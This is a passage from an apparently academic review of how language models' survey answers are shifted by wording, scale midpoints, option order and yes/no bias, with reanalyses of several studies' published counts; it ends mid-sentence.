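Even in these three models, a habit of saying yes may not be the cause. The rewording replaces two named views with "yes" and "no", removes the competing view from most of the questions, and hints at the answer the questioner expects. Any of these changes could lead the models to choose the first view more often.

Such changes have less effect on people who are sure of their opinion. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers to the original question. Across all five biases, they report no link between this uncertainty and the size of the change for seven of the nine models. For acquiescence alone, however, their table shows significant positive correlations in seven models, mostly weak ones. Part of this could be due to chance, because a share estimated from 50 answers varies more from one batch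 to the next when it is near one half than when it is near 0 or 1.

### Scales without a middle option

On 126 other questions, Tjuatja and colleagues compared a four-option scale with a five-option scale that had a middle option. When the middle option is removed, people tend to move to the mild options on either side of it, such as "favor" and "oppose", rather than to "strongly favor" and "strongly oppose". Without the middle option, the combined share of the two mild options rose significantly in six models and fell slightly in Llama 2 13B.

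Answering at random would also raise the two mild options' combined share by 10 points, from 40% on a five-option scale to 50% on a four-option scale. Llama 2 70B's 12-point rise is therefore close to what random answers would give. A model that chooses options by their letter can score near zero, which may be why Llama 2 7B hardly changed.

Increases of 20 to 26 points, as in the Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are less likely to arise by chance. Unless removing the middle option also drew answers away from the ends of the scale, at least that share of answers must have been in the middle before. These models evidently chose the middle option often, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they did so out of habit or because they had neutral views on the questions. Rupprecht and colleagues later varied the middle option on questions about values.

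### What preference training changed

The Llama 2 chat models are base models that were trained further, including with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers. Tjuatja and colleagues report that this further training made the models less sensitive to changes that bias people, especially changes in wording, and more sensitive to misspellings. Misspelling significantly affected both the base and chat versions of a model in 29 comparisons. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of them, and 81% larger on average.

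For acquiescence, the first half of this result depends on model size. When the question suggested an answer, the 7B and 13B chat models did not change their answers significantly, unlike their base versions, but the 70B chat model changed more than its base version (11 points against 7). Removing the middle option is also an exception to the general result, because all three chat models reacted to it more strongly than their base versions did.

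A smaller reaction to a suggestion could mean that a model has firmer views or that it gives the same answer to almost everything, and the average change alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The researchers also found no general relationship between how closely a model's answers matched the American public's and how much its reactions to rewording resembled people's. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched public opinion about equally well but reacted to the changes very differently.

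### Five wordings of the same question

Braun objected to the "wouldn't you agree" wording. It isn't always clear whether "yes" to such a question means agreement, and survey research has found that the negative form affects people's answers too. He also considered 176 questions too few. (His count of 352 responses for the earlier study leaves out the 50 repetitions of each question.)

His own experiment used 7,595 short texts, all from legal datasets, which human annotators had already sorted into two classes. Some of the tasks need legal judgment, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. Others are mainly linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Braun asked about every text in five ways, which makes 37,975 question variations. For the definition task, the five wordings were:

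- neutral: what type of sentence is this, "Definition" or "Other"?
- yes/no: is the sentence defining a term?
- agree: do you agree that it is defining a term?
- negated: don't you agree that it is defining a term?
- disagree: do you disagree that it is defining a term?

Option A in the neutral wording always corresponds to "yes" in the next two wordings and "no" in the last one. Braun reasoned that if models acquiesce, they should say "yes" to the agree wording more often than they choose A in the neutral wording.

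Braun found the reverse in English. The models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often with the yes/no wording, and 29% to 187% more often with the agree wording, than they answered B with the neutral wording. With the disagree wording, "no" means that the model accepts the statement, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they answered B with the neutral wording. He concluded that the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, he found significant effects of wording but no clear pattern.

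### Agreeing and disagreeing with the same statement

Braun's published counts can be checked for consistency without a neutral wording of the question. A coherent respondent that says yes to "do you agree that this is a definition?" says no to "do you disagree that this is a definition?" for the same text. If it accepts the statement for a share *θ* of the texts, it says yes to the first question for *θ* of them and to the second for 1 − *θ*. The two shares should therefore add up to 1 for any *θ*, even if the respondent is wrong about every text.

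A habit of saying yes raises the sum. If the model says yes regardless of the question with probability *w*, says no regardless with probability *v*, and otherwise answers coherently, then

sum = 1 + *w* − *v*.

Random answers also add up to 100%, so noise in the sampled replies can't explain a large departure in either direction.

The table gives the share of "yes" answers among the 3,394 English answers to each wording, except for the neutral wording, where it gives the share of A answers. The percentages and sums are calculated from Braun's published counts, and this check is not a finding of his paper. The sums use the unrounded figures.

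| Model | Neutral: A | "Is it …?" | "Do you agree …?" | "Don't you agree …?" | "Do you disagree …?" | Agree + disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 57% | 98% |

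Llama-3.1-8B said yes 2,279 times when asked whether it agreed and 2,004 times when asked whether it disagreed. That is 4,283 "yes" answers about 3,394 texts, so the model must have said yes to both questions for at least 889 texts. Llama-3.3-70B must have done so for at least 1,020. If these models had a general bias toward "no", each model's "yes" answers to the two questions would add up to less than 100% of the number of texts. Only GPT-4o's total is below 100%, by less than two percentage points.

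People's answers also sum to more than 100%. In Krosnick's figures, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal and 10% disagreed with both, which gives a sum of 112%. Four of Braun's models exceed that. The comparison is loose because the human studies asked about opinions and reversed the statement itself, while Braun changed the verb from "agree" to "disagree".

With the other yes/no wordings too, all five models answered "yes" more often as the question invited it more strongly, from "is it" to "do you agree" to "don't you agree". The total increase was between 5 and 16 points. The possible answers were "yes" and "no" each time, so a fixed preference for one of these words can't explain the increase. This resembles the acquiescence that Braun was looking for, although his doubts about what "yes" means still apply to "don't you agree".

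The sums for the other languages, again calculated from his counts, are less uniform. In Polish they exceed 100% for all five models, with Llama-3.3-70B at 162% and GPT-4o at 132%. In German they range from 85% for Mistral to 134% for Llama-3.3-70B.

All of these sums depend on the labels in Braun's main table, which are very probably correct. In the text, Braun describes the answers to the disagree wording as inverted, so that "no" counts as a positive answer, but the detailed results for each task add up to the numbers that the main table labels "yes". If those numbers were "no" answers, Gemma and GPT-4o would each have been wrong more than 90% of the time on two English tasks that they handled well in the agree wording.

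### Why the neutral wording suggests the opposite

Braun's conclusion comes from comparing every other wording with the neutral one, which is itself biased. Human annotators assigned 1,679 of the 3,394 English texts (49%) to class A. With the neutral wording, Llama-3.1-8B chose A for 86% of all the texts, Mistral for 80% and Gemma for 88%.

Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 86% of the time under the neutral wording, and answered "yes" 59% of the time when the question changed to "is it …?". It went from 479 B answers to 1,391 "no" answers, which the paper reports as an increase of 190%. The percentage is so large partly because the neutral wording had produced few B answers. The model still said "yes" more often than the annotators would have. Measured against the correct answers, Gemma also leans toward "yes" on this wording, while Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o lean toward "no".

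Most of the English shift toward "no" comes from one task, in which the models decided whether each of 1,246 contract clauses sets a cap on liability. Exactly half of the clauses do. In the neutral wording, the options were "Cap" and "Uncapped". Mistral answered "Cap" every time, and Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o did so for more than 98% of the clauses. When the question instead asked whether the clause specifies a cap, Mistral and GPT-4o said yes for fewer than one in five. This task makes up 37% of the English texts but accounts for between 72% and 86% of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral and Gemma. In Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, the other tasks together shifted toward "yes", so this task accounts for more than the whole shift. On the definition task, three of the five models gave the "definition" answer more often with the yes/no wording.

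A preference for the first option may not have caused the high neutral scores. "Uncapped" makes a stronger claim than "no", since a clause that doesn't mention liability sets no cap but hardly makes liability uncapped. The word "cap" may also have been the more natural answer to a question about liability. Braun did not test the neutral wording with the options reversed, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

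### A habit of saying yes, or a misread "disagree"

Extra "yes" answers can also come from misreading. A model that overlooks the "dis" in "disagree" will say yes to both questions about any statement it accepts. It will also say no to both questions about any statement it rejects, so the sum rises only if it accepts more statements than it rejects. If the model misreads the question with probability *r*, equally often for all texts, then

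sum = 1 + *r*(2*θ* − 1).

Llama-3.1-8B accepted 67% of the statements, so its sum would reach 126% if it misread about three quarters of the disagree questions. Gemma would reach its sum by misreading a little over half. Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B accepted fewer than half of the statements, so misreading the disagree questions at the same rate for every statement would push their sums below 100%. Explaining their sums also requires either a tendency to say yes or misreading that happens mainly when they accept the statement.

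The results for single tasks help to distinguish a habit of answering yes from a misreading, because a model that misreads the question answers yes more often when the statement is true. When asked whether it disagreed that a sentence was a definition, Llama-3.1-8B answered yes for 56% of real definitions and 22% of other sentences, the reverse of the correct pattern. Gemma (76% and 36%) and Mistral (97% and 67%) showed the same reversal. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes for at least 98% of each group. When asked whether it agreed, it had also answered yes for 661 of the 691 real definitions, so it must have answered yes to both questions for at least 651 of them.

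Misreading also varies by task. For 93% of the liability clauses without a cap, Gemma answered that it disagreed there was one. It gave the same answer for only 16% of the clauses with a cap, so it mostly read the question correctly on this task. A model needs the same skill to answer reverse-keyed questionnaire items.

A sum near 100% doesn't prove consistency either, because answers of yes to both questions can cancel out answers of no to both. GPT-4o's sum on the definition task is 99%, but it is 115% for real definitions and 83% for the other sentences. The model must have said yes to both questions for at least 102 real definitions and no to both for at least 110 other sentences, together about a sixth of the task. Braun published the individual responses, so these contradictions could be counted exactly.

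In part of the earlier experiment, Tjuatja and colleagues asked models, on 40 topics, whether something should be allowed and whether it should be forbidden. They subtracted the share answering "yes" to the second question from the share answering "no" to the first. Subtracting this difference from 100%, as before, gives the sum of the two "yes" shares. The sum is 160% (7B), 155% (13B) and 142% (70B) for the base versions of Llama 2, between 96% and 107% for their chat versions, and 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

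The base models therefore often agreed with both allowing and forbidding the same thing, and preference training seems to have removed most of this excess. These sums are rougher than Braun's because some of the paired questions aren't exact opposites. "Yes" was also always option A, so a preference for the letter A would have the same effect as a habit of agreeing.

### Yes and no in other models

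A newer benchmark tests 29 models on questions whose correct answers follow from logic. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, wrote 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One type states that a person will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that they might be there. The correct answer is yes, and it becomes no if the question asks whether this is false. Other prompts ask about invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably", for which the correct answers are the other way round. The measure of bias is

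bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct.

The bias score runs from −1 for a model that always says no to +1 for one that always says yes. The researchers gave equal weight to valid and invalid inferences and to plain and negated questions. A model that ignored every negation would lose as much accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" as on those whose correct answer is "no", so this error alone would leave the score at zero. This is an advantage over the sum calculated from Braun's counts, because misreading can shift that sum.

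The bias was positive in 15 models and negative in 14, ranging from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the model. It also depends on the inference. In the inference from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned toward "yes", but on two invalid inferences the models split almost evenly. Llama-3.1-8B, which said yes too often in Braun's experiment, had a bias of only +0.03 here, and its accuracy was close to chance on every kind of question.

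The bias was usually weaker in larger models, though the opposite was true of DeepSeek-R1. In stronger models, part of the bias comes from trouble with negated questions. Gemma 4 31B had a bias of −0.20, but on questions without negation it was right 98% of the time for both valid and invalid inferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward "yes" even without negation, accepting 99% of the valid inferences but rejecting only 65% of the invalid ones. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the first word of each answer, so the same models might do better when they reason first.

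The benchmark also supports Braun's objection to negative questions. In one comparison, Hasan and colleagues asked "is it incorrect that …?" and "is it not correct that …?" about the same inferences. The two questions have the same logical answer, but English speakers often use the second to invite agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 24% of the first kind and 85% of the second, while Claude Opus 4.7 said yes to 10% and 66%. Of the 29 models, 22 said yes more often to the second kind. The benchmark counts many of these answers as errors, but a person who took "is it not correct" as an invitation to agree would give the same ones. It is therefore hard to tell whether a "yes" to "wouldn't you agree" reflects a habit of agreeing or ordinary knowledge of how people use the phrase.

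On moral questions, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models often give the same answer, yes or no, when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) later tested ten frontier models on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface form. Several of the newest models hardly changed their answers when the question was flipped, but this concealed a strong tendency toward one verdict. A small overall difference can hide large effects that cancel, as with GPT-4o's sum.

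### Correcting the answers

In people, a bias toward "yes" could come from social pressure or from how often they hear the word. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested the second explanation on language models, because these learn from text and have no conversation partner to please. They gave 16 open models two sets of questions, each with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. One set asked about general properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other asked about situations, each described in a sentence.

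Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the first set, but three of them leaned toward "no" on the second. Adding two worked examples changed the direction of the bias for some families. Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions. Bhatt and Ivanova take the mixed directions as evidence that the human bias toward "yes" is mainly social. That evidence is suggestive at best, since the text models learn from differs greatly from the speech people hear.

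They also tried two corrections. The first measures how probable "yes" and "no" are when the model sees no question at all, and subtracts these scores from its answers. It often overcorrected, and in one condition it reversed the average bias and left it slightly larger than before. The second estimates the bias from the questions themselves. It calculates

*c* = ½ × (mean log-probability of "yes" − mean log-probability of "no")

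on 80% of the questions and uses *c* to move the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together on the rest. This removed most of the bias in every condition and slightly improved average accuracy. The success of the second method suggests that the bias belongs to a model's response to a particular set of questions, and that no single yes/no preference of the model can be measured once and removed everywhere.

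The second correction works because half of the correct answers are "yes". But a model with no agreement bias wouldn't necessarily say "yes" to half of a set of opinion questions. If a model supports most of the proposals in a survey because it views them favourably, the correction would treat that support as bias and pull the answers toward an even split, making the model look neutral when it isn't.

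Pairing each statement with its opposite solves this problem, because a coherent respondent then says yes to half the questions whatever its views are. Suppose a model says yes to a statement with 90% probability and to its opposite with 40%. As with letter preferences, the estimate of the model's preference for the statement depends on how its habit of saying yes works. The estimate is 79% if the habit multiplies the odds of "yes", and 86% if it produces a fixed share of "yes" answers regardless of content.

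Either way, a clear attitude remains after the correction, but only if the model understands the opposite statement. Braun's results for "disagree" suggest that some models often don't.

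## World Values Survey questions with and without a middle option

Recoding or reversing a scale leaves the middle option in place, so researchers have to add or remove that option to see whether it attracts answers. Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option to a four-option scale for questions about values, and the average answers of all nine models moved toward the centre. Random answering doesn't explain this shift. A habit of choosing the middle could explain it, but other explanations are also possible.

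### Twelve versions of each question

The questions come from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Rupprecht and colleagues took 62 of its 259 core questions, six or seven from each of ten topics, such as trust in people, confidence in institutions and whether certain acts are morally justifiable. The scales had 3 to 10 options, followed by "don't know".

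Each model answered every question in its original form and in eleven altered versions. One version reversed the list of options, one left out "don't know", and one added a plea not to refuse because the answer was important for research. To test the effect of a middle option, the researchers added one, such as "neutral", to scales with an even number of options and removed it from scales with an odd number. Gemini 1.5 Flash worded the added options, and the researchers checked them by hand. The other versions contained typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase, and one combined a paraphrase with a reversed list. Each of the nine models answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. All the models were instruction-tuned, and they ranged from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

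### How the middle option moved the average answer

The researchers measured how far the mean answer *M* lay from the centre of the scale *C*, in scale points:

*D* = |*C* − *M*|.

The table gives *D* with the middle option minus *D* without it, so a negative number indicates that the mean was closer to the centre with the middle option. The last two columns give the share of interviews that ended in "don't know" or an unusable answer.

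| Model | 2 vs 3 options | 4 vs 5 options | 10 vs 11 options | No usable opinion, without middle | No usable opinion, with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.28 | −0.22 | −1.11 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.13 | 22.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.05 | −0.28 | +0.39 | 22.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.16 | −0.53 | +0.78 | 32.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −0.33 | −0.47 | −1.11 | 10.6% | 2.5% |
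| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.30 | −0.26 | +1.60 | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.02 | −0.28 | −1.08 | 8.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.42 | −0.23 | −2.28 | 43.0% | 30.7% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.26 | 17.7% | 16.1% |

Every model moved inward in the comparison of four and five options, but three models moved outward on the shorter and longer scales. Rupprecht and colleagues single out Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini and Mistral as the larger models that moved inward on all three scale lengths. Llama-3.1-8B and Yi did too, so size is at best a weak predictor of direction.

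A mean near the centre doesn't require any middle answers, so the researchers also used a binomial test to check whether the models chose the middle option more often than they would if all options were equally likely. The models did so mainly on longer scales. With eleven options, every model except Llama-3.2-1B chose the middle significantly more often than chance.

The test doesn't establish the paper's additional claim that the middle is more popular than any other option on the eleven-option scale. Chance is 9% with eleven options, so a model could pass the test by choosing the middle 15% of the time and some other option 40% of the time. The p-values may also be too small. On the longest scales with a middle option, five of the nine models gave essentially the same answer to a question in all 25 repeats, so their repeats add almost no information. Suppose a model chooses the middle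 on two of six questions in every repeat. Counting each repeat as a separate answer gives 50 out of 150 and a p-value of practically zero, while counting each question once gives a p-value of about 0.10.

### Would random answers move inward too?

Adding a middle option brings even random answers closer to the centre on average. If the endpoints are at distance 1 from the centre, the options of a four-point scale are at distances 1, ⅓, ⅓ and 1, with an average of 0.67. On a five-point scale the distances are 1, ½, 0, ½ and 1, with an average of 0.60. Averaging the distances of single answers would therefore show a small "central tendency" even if the answers were random.

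Rupprecht and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far the mean answer was from the centre of the scale. A random respondent's expected mean is at the centre of both scales. With 25 answers per question, chance alone would put the mean about 0.18 scale points from the centre with four options and 0.23 with five, a slight change that is the opposite of what a midpoint bias would produce.

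Measuring in scale points also makes an inward shift harder to obtain. The answer "rather important" is half a point from the centre of a four-point scale, but a full point from the centre of a five-point scale. A model that ignored the new option and kept giving this answer would appear to move outward by 0.5. If all of a model's answers are on one side of the centre, at an average distance *d*, and a share *m* of them moves to the new middle option, then

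change in *D* = 0.5 − *m*(*d* + 0.5).

A typical shift of −0.25 would require 75% of the answers to move to the middle option if they had all been mild, and 38% if they had all been at an endpoint. These figures assume that the researchers measured each distance from the centre of its own scale and that the middle option drew equally from all the other answers. On those assumptions, the models chose the middle option often. The earlier experiment with Pew questions suggested the same for the Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

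### "Don't know" and the last place in the list

When a survey doesn't offer "don't know", people without an opinion may choose a middle category instead, which survey researchers call opinion floating. Rupprecht and colleagues found a weak tendency to do this in some smaller models, particularly Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, but no model showed it consistently. The larger models' answers hardly changed when "don't know" was removed.

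This stability is unsurprising for Llama-3.3-70B, which never answered "don't know" to the original questions and so had no such answers to redistribute. Qwen is a better test, because 40% of its original interviews produced no usable opinion. When "don't know" was removed, that share fell to 5.6%, and Qwen's mean answer on four-point scales moved 0.49 points toward the centre. Other changes don't fit the explanation. Yi had given an opinion in more than 93% of the original interviews, yet its mean on ten-point scales moved 2.95 points away from the centre.

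Removing "don't know" also makes one end of the scale the last option in the list, and all nine models showed a recency bias, a preference for the last option. They chose the original first option more often when the list was reversed and that option came last. The increase was between 5% and 189% in eight models and 2,027% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the source of the paper's statement that models favour the last option "up to 20 times". For an increase that large, Llama-3.1-8B must have originally chosen the option in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reversing the list also moved "don't know" from the end to the beginning, and Llama-3.1-8B's share of interviews without a usable opinion fell from 18.8% to 1.7%. Some of the extra answers at the new end of the list probably came from interviews that would otherwise have had no usable opinion.

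The order of the answer options also affects how often Qwen appears to refuse. On questions about elections, it gave no usable opinion 91.3% of the time, which Rupprecht and colleagues take as a possible sign of restrictions on sensitive topics. The rate was 34.0% with the options reversed and zero without "don't know". A strict ban on the topic would still have applied without that option, so Qwen's training can at most have made it more likely to choose "don't know" when available.

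The last two columns of the table suggest that models partly use the middle option in place of "don't know". Seven of the nine models had fewer interviews without a usable opinion when the scale had a middle option. On the election questions, such interviews fell from 34.0% to 5.3% of Gemini's total. This substitution can't explain the inward shift of Llama-3.3-70B, which always gave a usable opinion, with or without a middle option.

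### Four reasons for an answer in the middle

A model may choose the middle option because it does so on any scale, because its position on the question is moderate, because its developers trained it not to take sides, or because it has no consistent position and the scale offers no better way to express that. Survey researchers face the same ambiguity with people. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) draws on their work to argue that a middle category is no substitute for letting respondents decline to answer. It cites a finding by the political scientist Robert Johns that a middle category makes answers more valid on topics where many people are truly neutral, and less valid on polarizing topics.

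Three changes to the same question would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter can add an option such as "I would rather not say". The experimenter can also relabel the scale so that its middle option is no longer neutral, for example with "not important", "slightly important", "important", "very important" and "extremely important". The third change is to remove both the middle option and the opt-out, then vary the wording and order. The table lists the answers each explanation predicts.

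| Reason for the middle answer | Opt-out added | Middle option now means "important" | Neither middle nor opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Stays in the middle | Stays in the middle | Mild options, whatever the question |
| Moderate position | Stays in the middle | Moves to an option with a weaker meaning | Mild options, on a steady side if there is any leaning |
| Trained reluctance | Moves to the opt-out, mainly on disputed topics | No clear prediction | Possibly a steady side |
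| No consistent position | Moves to the opt-out on any topic | No clear prediction | Changes with wording and order |

Rupprecht and colleagues covered part of this design. They varied the middle option while "don't know" was available, and varied "don't know" on the original scale, but never removed or added both for the same question. They also didn't shift the meaning of the scale, which is the most direct test of whether a model answers out of habit.

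### Models that may decline to choose

In one case, adding a middle option removed an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it answered "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included one.

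Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the forced choice. That is plausible, but the five-point result doesn't establish what the neutral answers mean. Someone who believes that all lives have equal value would give neutral answers, and so would a model trained to say so. Presenting each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for the first or last country, so the ranking could reflect a weak but systematic tendency rather than noise. Such a tendency would decide the answer only when "no preference" isn't available.

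In a larger experiment, *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether forced answers contain information that neutral ones leave out. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they ranked higher, then derived a second ranking of the same 16 values from the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. In one condition the models had to choose. In another they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they gave one of these neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions.

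Dropping the neutral answers made the abstract ranking a better predictor of forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If the models had firm priorities when they answered "Depends", forcing them to choose should have made the ranking more accurate, but it made the ranking less accurate. Many of the forced answers therefore seem to have reflected little or no preference, while the answers that models gave without being forced seem to have reflected something more stable.

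When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking. The same dilemmas had produced rankings that partly matched the models' stated priorities when the models were forced to choose. A model that answers neutrally can therefore still have a measurable tendency, and discarding all neutral answers can remove evidence as well as noise.

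An opt-out has less effect on some measures of social bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Skip" to yes/no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to direct comparisons. Models used these options, especially in the comparisons, but the measured preference rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points. How often a model abstained was only weakly related to how strongly it leaned when it answered. In the comparisons, the opt-out always came last, so recency bias may have led models to choose it more often. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat abstention as proof that no preference exists.

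### Neutral answers in free text

Free-text answers show whether a model avoids a question, explains a compromise or sets out several views. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model answered all 84 prompts with balanced text presenting several perspectives. A forced agree–disagree question can't record such an answer, and the paper argues that the left-wing lean in earlier political tests may therefore be a product of the format.

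The same study estimated partisanship with a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The instruction-tuned model's scores were close to zero, but almost all fell slightly on the Republican side, although the text itself was neutral. The scores fit a trained reluctance to take sides better than a habit of choosing the middle of a list, since there was no list. They are weaker evidence of a hidden opinion, because a small constant offset may only reflect where the probe's boundary lies.

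This reluctance should be most visible on disputed topics. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of controversial issues, reports it in Claude Opus 4 and suggests that Anthropic deliberately trained the model not to answer questions about its political views. The benchmark can't test that hypothesis. Not every model defaults to neutrality. On the full benchmark, the other models tended to take the "pro" side of an issue, and Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, 78.8% of the time.

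It is also unclear whether the middle of a scale is neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have given no argument for treating the zero point of a political test as neutral. The study defines a neutral response as one that people on opposing sides of an issue approve of. A refusal with no slant may not meet this definition, because it may satisfy neither side.

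### Who agrees with a model in the middle

Midpoint answers affect which people a model seems to represent, as well as the model's own score. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They asked each model 47 questions, 20 times each, on topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. The models were asked for a number but could word the rest of the reply freely, and a model's most frequent answer to a question counted as its position.

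If *x* is a person's answer and *a* is the model's, both placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between them is

agreement = 1 − |*x* − *a*|.

The study averages this agreement over the questions that all ten models answered. For a model that always gives the exact centre, the agreement is 1 − |*x* − ½|. It is 1 for a person who answers in the middle and falls to 0.5 for someone who answers at either end, whatever opinions those answers express.

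A random model also agrees most with moderate people. If its answer *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its expected distance from a person at *x* is the average of *x* − *u* below that point and *u* − *x* above it:

∫₀¹ |*x* − *u*| d*u* = *x*²/2 + (1 − *x*)²/2 = ¼ + (*x* − ½)².

The expected agreement is therefore

¾ − (*x* − ½)².

| Artificial respondent | Agreement with a person at the centre | Halfway to an end | At an end |
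|---|---|---|---|
| Random, continuous scale | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Random, five options | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Always the centre | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the census study, uniform answers favoured groups whose members were evenly split; here they favour individuals who give moderate answers.

Real models' scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. If people's answers were spread evenly over the options, an artificial respondent answering at random would score between 0.60 and 0.64 on scales with five to eleven options, and one always choosing the midpoint would score between 0.70 and 0.73. Six of the ten models scored close to the random figure, between 0.58 and 0.61, and the other four scored close to the midpoint figure, between 0.70 and 0.75. These comparisons are only rough because people's real answers are not evenly spread. They also assume that the study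 divides distances by the length of the scale, as its appendix indicates, although the main text mentions the number of options. Even so, the model with the highest score doesn't necessarily have the values closest to people's.

The models with the highest scores are also those that Wightman and colleagues associate with middle answers. In the main text, they name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as models that tend to answer near the middle. In the appendix, they instead name Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, because these models' agreement with people clearly fell as people's answers became more extreme. Random answers would also produce this decline, but both models were far too consistent to be answering randomly. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 repeats for 77% of the questions, and Mistral Large for 66%.

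Reluctance to answer may explain some of the midpoint answers, but probably not all. Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer in 20.8% of its replies, while Mistral Large did so in 0.8%. The comparison leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. The final score for a model like Opus 4.7 therefore covers the questions it was most likely to answer with a number.

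To check how far midpoint answers could distort their group comparisons, Wightman and colleagues calculated how much an artificial respondent that always gives the exact centre of the scale would agree with each social group. No real model can do this on the 21 questions about personal values, because they have six options and the centre is 3.5. The artificial respondent agreed more with some groups than with others, even though it has no values. The overall pattern didn't match the main results, in which people with more education and higher incomes agreed more with the models. The researchers conclude that extreme or moderate answering can't explain the main results as a whole, but may contribute to them for some groups.

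Midpoint answering could explain small gaps between groups' scores more easily than large ones. Against a respondent who always chooses the middle option, a group's score falls by exactly as much as its answers' average distance from the middle increases. Muslim respondents had the lowest average score of any social group, 0.035 below the general average. Moving 14% of a group's answers one option outward on a five-point scale would lower its score by that much. The gap between Sweden, the highest-scoring country, and Bulgaria, the lowest, was 0.09, which would require moving more than a third of the answers.

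Midpoint answers can score well on other measures too. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small open models 143 World Values Survey questions and calculated the squared difference between their answers and a country's average answers. When Mistral wrote out its reasoning before choosing a number, its squared difference from the US averages was 0.022, about the same as between Western countries. A respondent who always chose the centre would do equally well if the US averages were typically 0.15 from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1.

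Mistral's average answers were close to Americans', but the relationships between its answers were different. Libovický treated repeated conversations as separate respondents and checked which answers rose and fell together. These relationships were considerably stronger for Mistral than among Americans, so it wasn't simply repeating the midpoint, which would have produced none. Mistral's pattern also differed from the American one more than any two countries' patterns in the comparison differed from each other.

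## Personality and risk tests given to 56 models

An attitude moves answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing moves them in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues used this difference to test 56 instruction-tuned models, and attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between the models on five personality traits to the habit of agreeing. In people, the share was 9% to 16%. These figures measure differences between the models, so they don't show whether all the models share a trait.

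The researchers tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten commercial ones. All of them took the IPIP-NEO-300, which measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 20,993 people. The models also took 24 tests of risk preference that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. Some of these are questionnaires about taking risks, and others are choices between gambles. Counting each personality trait as a separate test, the models took 29 tests.

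In a gambling task, varying which label marks the risky option can serve the same purpose as keying. If B is the risky gamble in one problem and A is the risky gamble in the next, someone who likes risk will choose B and then A, while a model that simply prefers the label B will choose B both times.

### Two estimates for each respondent

Meyer and colleagues describe a respondent's answer *x* to an item as

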